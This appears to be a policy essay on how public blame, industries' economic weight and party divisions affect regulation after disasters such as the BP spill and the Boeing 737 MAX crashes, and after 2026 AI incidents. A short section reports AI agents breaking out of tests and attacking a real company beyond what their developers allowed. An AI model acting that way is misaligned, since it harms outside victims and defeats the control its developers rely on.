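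Blaming a dangerous person can also lead to regulation. Extreme risk protection orders let a court temporarily remove someone's guns. After the Parkland shooting, news coverage of these orders rose sharply, as did the number of state proposals for them. *News media coverage of extreme risk protection order policies* found that the articles rarely included evidence on whether the orders work. The laws are binding, but they apply only to the few people whom somebody has reported. That makes them easier for Republican legislators to accept, but they do nothing to stop a gunman whom nobody suspected.

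### BP and the rest of the oil industry

In June 2010 the heads of other large oil companies told a House subcommittee that they would not have drilled BP's well the way BP did. If BP was simply reckless, other companies had no reason to change, and it was unfair to stop them from drilling. Subcommittee members answered that the companies' own plans for a spill in the Gulf were nearly identical to BP's. Several discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.

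President Obama's commission also concluded that the causes were systemic, rather than the fault of one rogue company. It found that BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton had all made serious mistakes. Because the two contractors worked for companies across the industry, it concluded that a similar blowout could well happen again without reform.

BP received by far the largest punishment. It pleaded guilty to eleven counts of manslaughter and other crimes, and agreed in 2012 to pay $4 billion. Prosecutors also charged the two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence, and a jury acquitted the other. Congress passed no new drilling-safety law, so this case is the clearest example of punishment without regulation. But the Senate bill failed because it lacked 60 votes,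 and many of its opponents wanted BP punished but objected to the bill's costs.

### The Boeing pilot and the company

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and followed anti-fraud laws. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. That October, a grand jury indicted one of the two, Mark Forkner, on charges of deceiving the FAA group that decides what training pilots need, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

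Forkner's lawyers told the jury that engineers had not informed him of changes to MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, and that Boeing and FAA officials had made him a scapegoat (HeraldNet's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). The jury acquitted him in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation (the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*). Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer who had worked on the MAX, agreed with the verdict but said Forkner was "certainly not innocent", calling him a small part of "a bigger Boeing machine" (AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*). Prosecutors never charged anyone else, and the Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* criticises them for pursuing a mid-level employee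 rather than senior officers and directors.

The case against the company lasted much longer:

- In May 2024, four months after the door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty.
- Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024 and told the two sides to negotiate again.
- In May 2025, under President Trump, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to victims' families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality.
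- O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" but said he had no authority to refuse it, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).
- An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

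Prosecutors defended the deal by saying that a jury might acquit Boeing, as one had acquitted Forkner. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal (WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026)). Other families fought it in court, and their lawyer, Paul Cassell, objects in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the Fifth Circuit called their challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. The new fund gives each victim's estate about $1.28 million, and a law firm has announced that payments are starting (AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the failures behind the door-plug accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's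 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

The criminal fraud case treated the FAA as the victim of Boeing's lies, so it barely addressed delegated certification. The House investigation found that the agency had also failed at its own job. The criminal case did not take the place of reform, because Congress changed the law in December 2020, before prosecutors charged anyone. Legislators were not relying on the prosecutors' account, since the House committee had published its own account of the wider failures three months earlier.

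### Equifax, Facebook and the banks

Equifax's former chief executive, Richard Smith, told Congress in October 2017 that an employee had failed to pass on the notice to install a software fix. The day before, the company had fired a senior manager for not forwarding an email about it. The House Oversight Committee's Republican staff later found much broader neglect, including a security certificate that Equifax had left expired for 19 months, which disabled a tool that might have detected the hackers. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. They were clearly to blame, but American courts could not reach them, so stricter duties on companies like Equifax were the only remedy likely to protect anyone.

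Facebook at first blamed Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge University researcher whose quiz app had collected the data, and suspended him and Cambridge Analytica from its platform. Kogan had broken Facebook's rules by passing the data on, but he called himself a scapegoat because Facebook had let many other apps collect data about users' friends. Facebook's own review supported part of his defence, and by September 2019 the company had suspended tens of thousands of apps, though not all of them had misused data. By then most of the anger was directed at Facebook. Anger at a company helps supporters of regulation more than anger at a researcher, because a privacy law can bind companies.

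The financial crisis had the opposite problem, because few individuals were held responsible. After the savings and loan failures of the 1980s, prosecutors convicted more than a thousand people. After 2008 they convicted only one fairly senior Wall Street banker of a crime closely connected to the crisis. He was Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, who received 30 months in prison for hiding losses on mortgage bonds. In 2009 a jury acquitted two managers of failed Bear Stearns hedge funds. Many of the worst decisions were probably legal, and fraud is hard to prove when executives can say they believed their own forecasts. Congress still passed Dodd-Frank, but Coffee argues that the public never had a clear idea of whom to blame. If he is right, this may have made the strict rules harder to defend later, when banks asked for looser ones and few voters remembered why the strict ones existed.

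### Explanations of the 2026 AI incidents

Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to badly configured tests, which in Stone's terms is an inadvertent cause. That explanation suggests better testing procedures, which companies can adopt without a law. Hawley's hearing had "Rogue AI" in its title. If the agents themselves are the danger, the natural remedy is the power to shut them down, as in the Kill Switch Act.

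At the hearing, Hawley also described the July breach as a product failure, the kind that leads to recalls or lawsuits in other industries. Krishnan points out that this put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, which preferred voluntary commitments. People who blame the race between AI companies think liability for one company is not enough, because a company that became more careful alone might fall behind. They want limits that bind every developer. Speaker Johnson cited a similar race, with China, as an argument against a moratorium.

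These explanations can all be true. OpenAI had told its agents to look for ways into systems, the test did not contain them, and they went on to attack a real company. "Rogue" is a fair description of agents that go beyond what their developers allowed. But nobody can fine a model or make it compensate a victim, so blaming the model leaves open who should have prevented the harm. That is a reason to prefer the explanations that involve the developer.

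The closest opinion research concerns self-driving cars. In experiments published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they put less of the blame on the machine. The researchers worried that the public would underreact to faults in automated cars, and suggested that federal rules might work better than leaving safety standards to juries.

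Blame fell in much the same way in a real case in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators mainly blamed the driver but also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly and supervised its drivers badly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. AI agents often have no equivalent of a safety driver, so people might blame the developer more for an incident like the July breach, though the car experiments are not enough to show this.

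### When the individual is to blame

Failures in gun law do not make a mass murderer less responsible for his murders. The same facts can justify both punishing him and changing the law, because punishment depends on what he did and a new law depends on whether it would prevent other deaths. Blaming the gunman is an evasion only when someone uses it as a reason not to consider changing the law, though gun-control advocates sometimes talk as if it always were.

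When an accident involves carelessness, investigators can ask whether another competent person in the same job would probably have made the same mistake. If so, firing the employee will not make the next accident much less likely. The answer is clearly yes for the Equifax manager, since a company holding data on most American adults should not depend on one email. Forkner's case is harder to judge. He pressed airlines to accept less pilot training, but so did Boeing, which had a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training. The answer is no for FTX's founder, who took his customers' money. Existing law already covered his crime, so new rules would have helped mainly by exposing it sooner.

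Systemic explanations can also protect the guilty. If a whole company's culture is blamed, the executives who shaped it may keep their jobs and bonuses while shareholders pay the fine. A rule can reduce this problem by making a named person responsible in advance. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and threatens prison for knowingly false certifications. This has not made convictions easy. In 2005 a jury acquitted HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive charged under that provision. But certification makes it harder for chief executives to claim that the accounts were someone else's responsibility. The offshore drilling bill of 2010 included a similar requirement for oil executives.

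## Industries the economy depends on

Voters can blame an industry for a disaster and still depend on it for jobs, loans or savings. Officials who know this may hold back from strict rules even if no lobbyist has asked them to. Political scientists call this influence structural power. It affected how officials treated offshore drilling, banks and Boeing after their disasters. AI companies have been gaining it quickly. Structural power does little to explain why gun control failed.

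### Lindblom's argument and its critics

In *Politics and Markets* (1977) and a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison", the political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic case that governments' dependence on private investment discourages regulation. In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest and how many people to hire. A government cannot order them to do more, so it has to make investment attractive. If a new rule lowers expected profits, some firms will invest less, people will lose their jobs, and voters will blame the government. This can happen without firms coordinating or wanting to punish anyone. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight, which might please many voters but which no major party would try.

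Unlike structural power, lobbying and campaign money have an effect only when somebody uses them deliberately. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call this instrumental power. They argue that structural power mostly affects which proposals officials are willing to consider, while lobbying has more effect on the details. In their account, structural power also varies, depending on whether officials believe that investment will fall. A firm that cannot easily move its assets makes a less believable threat. Firms can move between American states more easily than between countries, so state governments have more reason to fear losing investment.

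This answers the common criticism of Lindblom that governments often regulate firms against their wishes. Culpepper notes in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) that earlier researchers struggled to explain why business loses so many political battles.

Lobbying can also create the fear that gives an industry structural power. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, notes that even economists may disagree about how a reform will affect investment, so it matters whose forecast officials trust. Businesses with good access to officials and the media are more likely to be believed. In Chile, mass student protests led President Michelle Bachelet to propose higher taxes on the rich in 2014. After business leaders warned of unemployment and lower investment, her government gave way on core parts of the bill.

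### Predicted and actual job losses from the drilling moratorium

The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling stopped work on 33 rigs in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil companies could tow the rigs to Brazil or West Africa, so the threat to jobs was believable. Several forecasts of the losses appeared within months.

| Forecast, 2010 | Jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Louisiana's state government, June | Up to 20,000 existing and future jobs within 18 months |
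| Interior Department, internal, July | About 23,000 |
| Joseph Mason, Louisiana State University, July | About 8,200 on the Gulf coast, 12,000 nationwide |
| Several federal agencies together, September | 8,000 to 12,000, temporarily |

Mason, an economist, argued in the Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010) that a ban would cost the region billions of dollars without addressing the causes of the accident. The institute is a free-market group that opposes most drilling restrictions, but his estimate was close to the government's later one, and the department that imposed the moratorium made the highest forecast.

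The actual losses seem to have been smaller. Most rig owners kept their crews and used the time for repairs, and only a handful of rigs left the Gulf. BP set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs, but only a few hundred people applied in the first round. Joseph Aldy, a Harvard economist, later compared employment along the Gulf coast with employment elsewhere in the region and found that jobs and wages rose in Louisiana's oil-producing parishes. His result also includes the effect of the clean-up, which employed thousands of people, so it does not show that the moratorium itself was harmless. A longer moratorium would probably have caused larger losses, since companies kept their crews partly because they expected to drill again soon.

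Gulf politicians made good use of the forecasts before the outcome was known. Governor Bobby Jindal of Louisiana cited the figure of 20,000 lost jobs, and in July about 11,000 people attended a rally against the moratorium in Lafayette. Senator Mary Landrieu blocked the confirmation of Jack Lew, President Obama's choice for budget director, for about two months to get drilling restarted. She had also received a lot of money from the oil industry, so it is hard to separate her motives, but even without that money she would have had reason to fear voters who opposed the moratorium.

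The administration nevertheless reissued the moratorium two days after the internal forecast of 23,000 lost jobs. Most of these jobs were in states that Obama had lost in 2008 and did not need to win. Structural power had more effect in the Senate, where Landrieu's vote mattered.

### Banks after 2008

Bank failures quickly threaten almost every voter, as Congress saw in September 2008. The House rejected the $700 billion bank rescue by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and the Dow Jones index fell about 7 percent that day. Four days later the House passed a revised bill by 263 to 171. The Senate had added tax breaks to attract votes, and banks had lobbied hard, but the market's fall was probably the main reason more than fifty members switched to yes.

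The argument then shifted to credit. In June 2010 the Institute of International Finance, a global association of banks, predicted that planned rules on capital and liquidity would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3 percent lower by 2015, with nearly ten million fewer jobs. A group of central banks and regulators estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would lower output by at most about 0.2 percent, so a three-point increase would lower it by at most about 0.6 percent. American employers added more than ten million jobs over the next five years, which makes the banks' forecast seem far too pessimistic, although nobody can know what would have happened without the rules.

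Regulators adopted the higher requirements but did not apply them fully until 2019, mainly to avoid restricting lending during the recovery. Fear of harming the economy also affected prosecutions. In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might damage the national economy. He later said people had misunderstood him.

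Banks depend on governments too. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, points out that countries with larger financial sectors had larger bailouts relative to their economies, but that the biggest banks in the American market make most of their money there. In October 2008 the Treasury pressed nine large banks to accept public capital, and even those that did not want it could hardly refuse, because the government regulated their main market.

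### Boeing and the threat to cancel an aircraft

Boeing matters to the economy because it is a large exporter with thousands of suppliers, and to the armed forces because it makes tankers, fighters and helicopters. In January 2020, while the 737 MAX was grounded, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said the company's problems could reduce that year's economic growth by as much as half a percentage point. The FAA still kept the aircraft grounded until November. If it had let an unsafe aircraft fly, it would have risked a third crash, which would have cost Boeing far more than the delay.

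Boeing's importance had more effect on later decisions. In 2022 Congress extended the deadline for cockpit alerts after the company threatened to cancel the MAX 10. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, a study of business influence under Obama, describes this kind of bargain, in which firms promise investment in exchange for policy concessions. A criminal conviction could also have put Boeing's defence contracts at risk, and the government accounts for more than a third of its revenue. Prosecutors gave other reasons for dropping their demand for a guilty plea in 2025, so it is unclear how much the risk to these contracts influenced them.

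The FAA's reliance on Boeing's engineers also gives the company influence. *Institutional Sources of Business Power* (2020) argues that companies gain power when governments delegate public functions to them, and that this power can grow as governments become locked into the arrangement. This is a better explanation than Boeing's share of exports for why delegated certification has survived.

### Guns show that economic weight is not necessary

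The firearms industry is tiny by comparison. Its trade association estimated that the industry, including suppliers and shops, contributed a little over $30 billion to the economy in 2012, about 0.2 percent of GDP. If every American gun factory had closed after Sandy Hook, few people outside a handful of towns would have noticed the effect on jobs. The background-check amendment did not threaten the factories anyway.

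Some gun companies tried the structural argument at the state level, where Hacker and Pierson would expect it to work best. In 2013, Magpul, a maker of ammunition magazines, said it would leave Colorado if the state limited magazine size. Colorado passed the limit and Magpul left. Beretta moved its production from Maryland to Tennessee after Maryland tightened its gun laws. Both companies carried out their threats, but too few jobs were at stake to stop either law. In the Senate, gun owners' votes were enough to block a bill even though no important industry depended on its defeat.

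### AI's weight in the American economy in 2026

The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's first estimate. Business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 percent, and within it, investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4 percent (Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026)). Five days before the midterm elections, President Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well" (Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). A president who relies on such figures has a reason to avoid rules that might slow investment.

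AI's share of growth is harder to measure than these figures suggest. If an American company buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so GDP does not change. After the government revised its figures in November, the economist Menzie Chinn calculated that investment in computers and software and imports of computers and chips roughly offset each other's effects on growth (Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026)). His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, where more of the spending stays in the country. In August PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) cited a much higher estimate. Such estimates depend heavily on how they treat imports.

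Spending on AI-related goods and services has risen by about 1.2 percent of GDP since early 2020, compared with about 1.5 percent at the same stage of the 1990s internet boom (Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*). If the spending stopped, imports would also fall, and foreign chipmakers would bear much of the loss. Data centres also employ few people once built, so AI companies cannot threaten local job losses as convincingly as the oil industry did in Louisiana.

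The economy is more exposed through savings and debt. Seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, at the end of 2025. About 58 percent of American families owned shares in 2022, many only through retirement accounts, and half of those families held less than about $52,000. A family with that amount in an S&P 500 index fund would lose nearly $9,000 if the seven companies lost half their value and all other shares held steady. The richest tenth of households own nearly 90 percent of shares, so they would bear most of the losses, but their spending supports other people's jobs. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that share gains are already driving consumption, because real wages have barely grown. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

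According to the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, borrowing for advanced computing in 2026 had reached $680 billion by October. It made up nearly a third of new investment-grade debt issued by non-financial companies, up from less than 6 percent three years earlier (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest*). Guarantees, leases and other commitments could bring the total above $3 trillion. The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and related companies (Mint, 2026, *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt*). In the survey behind the report, which had only 23 respondents, 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring.

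It is harder to show that this economic weight has already stopped a law. The best evidence comes from California, where OpenAI warned in August 2024 that SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic AI risks, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that SB 1047 judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, but he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

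### The argument about China

American AI companies are unlikely to move to China, so opponents of regulation warn instead that the United States could fall behind it. They argue that advanced AI will bring military and economic power, that the American lead is small, and that federal rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Speaker Johnson has used this argument, and Facebook had prepared a version of it years earlier. A photographer at the Senate hearing on Cambridge Analytica in April 2018 captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

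It is reasonable to worry that America's lead over China in AI is small. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. But how much a rule would shrink the lead depends on its design. If a developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI had to pay $100 million for audits and outside verification, that would be 1 percent of its spending. Delay could matter more, since a three-month review of each new model would use up half of a six-month lead. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a moratorium or a slow licensing system, but a weak one against incident reports and audits that run while development continues.

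Supporters of regulation have other replies:

- China regulates AI too. Since 2023 it has required many companies to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public. These rules mostly control political content, however, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits on dangerous capabilities.
- Some rules would protect the lead. A developer whose agents escape a test may also be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its models.
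- Access to advanced chips probably affects the race more than safety rules do, yet Nvidia has lobbied against limits on selling them to China.

Chip sales also divide the industry, because Anthropic has supported strict export limits. An official who hears the argument that regulation would help China needs to know which companies are making it and what they want to sell.

### When economic weight leads to regulation

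An industry's importance can also be a reason to regulate it. Banks face closer supervision than almost any other business because their failures hurt people who never dealt with them. Fear of that harm led Congress to rescue the banks in 2008, and it made doubling their capital easier to justify afterwards.

The Great Depression had a similar effect on a larger scale. Hacker and Pierson argue that before the 1930s, states avoided social insurance because they feared employers would leave. The Depression moved the decisions to Washington, where that threat mattered less, and Congress passed the Social Security Act of 1935 in a political climate hostile to business. Employers later softened parts of it, but the framework survived.

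An industry's economic importance therefore seems to protect it from regulation most before a failure, when the costs of a rule are visible and the harm it would prevent is still hypothetical. A failure that affects voters directly can reverse this, though a rescue may then reduce the pressure for regulation, as it probably did after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

AI's financial and safety dangers are different. If AI companies could not repay their debts, Congress would probably look at guarantees, leases and bank lending, which have little to do with whether an AI agent can break into a computer system. The two dangers would be linked only if a security failure caused the financial losses, for example by making customers stop using AI systems that the borrowers had counted on selling.

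## Party divisions over guns and over AI

After Sandy Hook, the divide between the parties over guns protected gun makers far more than their small economic importance did. Guns had not always split the parties this way. AI safety does not yet split them this way, but by autumn 2026 polls showed that Democratic voters were more worried about AI than Republican voters and more in favor of regulating it.

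### How gun control became a party issue

In 1968, after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, the platforms of both parties called for some control of firearms. The Senate passed the Gun Control Act that year by 70 votes to 17, and the opponents came mostly from southern and western states.

Party leaders moved first. The 1976 Republican platform opposed federal gun registration. In 1977 hardliners took over the NRA at its annual meeting, and in 1980 it endorsed a presidential candidate, Ronald Reagan, for the first time. The table shows the share of each party's voting members who took the stricter side in later votes.

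| Vote | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, House: loosening the 1968 act | 47% | 9% |
| 1993, House: Brady Act (checks on buyers at dealers) | 73% | 31% |
| 1994, House: assault weapons ban | 70% | 22% |
| 2013, Senate: checks at gun shows and online | 91% | 9% |
| 2019, House: checks on most private sales | 99% | 4% |

The bills differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, most House Republicans already opposed gun control in 1986, and the bigger change came among Democrats. In 1994, 77 House Democrats voted against the assault weapons ban, many of them from rural or southern districts. Republicans won the House that November and won many more of these seats over the next two decades. The parties in Congress divided over guns largely because voters replaced members, and less because members changed their minds.

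Voters divided along party lines more slowly. In the 1970s, large majorities of both parties' supporters in the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, favored requiring a police permit to buy a gun. By October 2022, Gallup found that 86 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans wanted stricter gun laws.

Gun-rights and gun-control groups were the last to align fully with one party. The NRA endorsed dozens of House Democrats as late as 2010, and gun-control groups supported the Republican Pat Toomey in 2016, but such cross-party support is now rare.

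This order suggests, but does not prove, that voters followed politicians' lead. Rural voters were moving to the Republicans for many other reasons and would have brought their views on guns with them. The NRA also helped change politicians' positions, so it is hard to separate the politicians' influence from the NRA's.

### What Democrats and Republicans think about AI

Until recently, Republicans and Democrats worried about AI at similar rates. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults by Pew Research Center (2025), 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

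The 2026 polls in the next table show a gap. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the question about the speed of AI development, from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. The ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos results are in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and the Georgia results are in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). The table paraphrases the questions.

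| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Worry* | | | |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | 63% | 47% |
| AI brings a high risk of more economic inequality | Same | 66% | 36% |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | Same | 40% | 24% |
| *Rules* | | | |
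| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | Same | 80% | 54% |
| Government should do more, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves | University of Georgia, 7–15 October, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | 82% | 61% |

Ipsos asked only half its sample several of the questions, so those figures are less precise, but the gaps of 16 to 30 points are too large to be due to chance. Pew asked a different question in 2025, so the two sets of polls don't show that the gap jumped from 1 point to 20 in a year.

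The partisan gap on AI regulation is less than half as wide as the one on guns. Most Republicans oppose stricter gun laws, but most want more regulation of AI. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans call it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Majorities of both parties told Ipsos that there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computers.

However, "more regulation" is vague, and there are fewer polls on particular rules. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for tests designed by the government. The article appeared on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so that news cannot explain the support. As with the 90 percent who backed background checks, support would probably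 drop once voters heard arguments against a specific bill.

Neither party has won most people's trust on AI yet. In the Ipsos poll, 26 percent trusted Democrats more, 19 percent trusted Republicans more, and 49 percent trusted neither. In April the parties had been about level.

### Do party cues change opinions on AI?

Direct experimental evidence on AI is hard to find, so the best guide is research on other issues. In an experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Donald Trump supported a conservative policy and others that he supported the liberal alternative. Many Republicans moved towards whichever policy they heard he favoured, especially those who approved of him strongly or knew little about politics. A president's position could therefore have a large influence on opinion about AI, where few voters have settled views.

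Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and supported data centres, and some Republicans seem to have followed him. In the Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, against 49 percent of other Republicans. MAGA Republicans were also the only group in which a majority (53 percent) wanted more data centres. But they might have liked AI anyway, or might approve of nearly everything Trump does.

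The cue has not turned most Republicans against regulation so far, since 54 percent still say the government does too little. In an experiment by Culpepper and colleagues, an article about Cambridge Analytica shifted the views of people on the left and right by similar amounts, which also suggests that technology companies can anger both sides.

Opinion on AI regulation also depends on who is in power. The Washington Times (2026) cites a Pew finding that 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the country to regulate AI well. Democrats usually have more faith in regulation, so the gap probably reflects who was president. If a Democrat wins in 2028, some Republicans may become warier of federal power over AI without changing their minds about the technology.

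### Divisions within the parties

Trump and Speaker Johnson have preferred self-regulation and a single national standard. Many other Republicans disagree. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress in 2025 to oppose the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also campaigned against it, and later signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Josh Hawley has worked with Democrats on several bills, including one with Dick Durbin of Illinois that would treat AI systems as products under liability law.

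Hawley wants companies to pay for the harm they cause, governors want to keep their states' powers, and Bannon distrusts the technology industry and its influence on Trump. These motives are enough to block a federal override of state laws, as the Senate's 99–1 vote showed in 2025, but may not be enough to pass a bill. Hawley supports liability, for example, but a governor may not support a federal licensing system.

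Democrats mostly agree that AI needs stricter rules but disagree about state laws. Amy Klobuchar was willing to negotiate a bill that would override them, and Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, supported a temporary moratorium on them in 2025. Maria Cantwell opposes a weak federal override, and Lori Trahan's new draft of the FRONTIER Act is closer to Cantwell's position.

Some on the left want to go much further. Crowell & Moring describe a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a safety agency. At the other end, Jimmy Panetta of California, whom the AI industry supported in 2026, stresses innovation and competitiveness.

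Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that Democrats would refuse broad preemption and that Trump would be unlikely to sign a bill without it. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser to a Republican chairman of the same agency, thought the two sides might agree on preemption limited to safety testing.

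### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They took Senate seats in Texas, Kansas, Iowa, Ohio and North Carolina, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026).

Polls seem to differ widely on how much AI influenced the vote. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI was the main reason for only 1 percent of votes (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

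Both figures can be right, because the exit poll let voters call any number of issues important, while Buchanan's figure counts only the people who put AI first. Someone who votes mainly on prices can also be angry about a data centre that might raise electricity bills. Voters' top concern was the economy, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). Buchanan's 1 percent is more useful for comparing AI with guns, because it comes closer to counting single-issue voters.

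Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, and that some were only zoning or approval rules. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Newsweek that support for the restrictions differed little between Democratic and Republican areas.

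Opposition to data centres helped Democrats a little. Most voters who opposed one in their community chose Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But most Republicans opposed one too and still voted Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a poll published by the advocacy group Climate Power that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, though the group had an interest in that result.

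Two Texas Republicans, Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton, turned against data centres during the year but still lost. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who mentioned data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had moved to the same position, which left Democrats with little to attack. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue.

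None of this shows that voters wanted safety rules for frontier models. People object to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise, as well as unease about AI. A law requiring companies to test their models would not address the bills, water use or noise.

### Spending for and against regulation

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results of a fight over AI policy between two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

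| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of about 85 percent, partly because many of its candidates held safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado.

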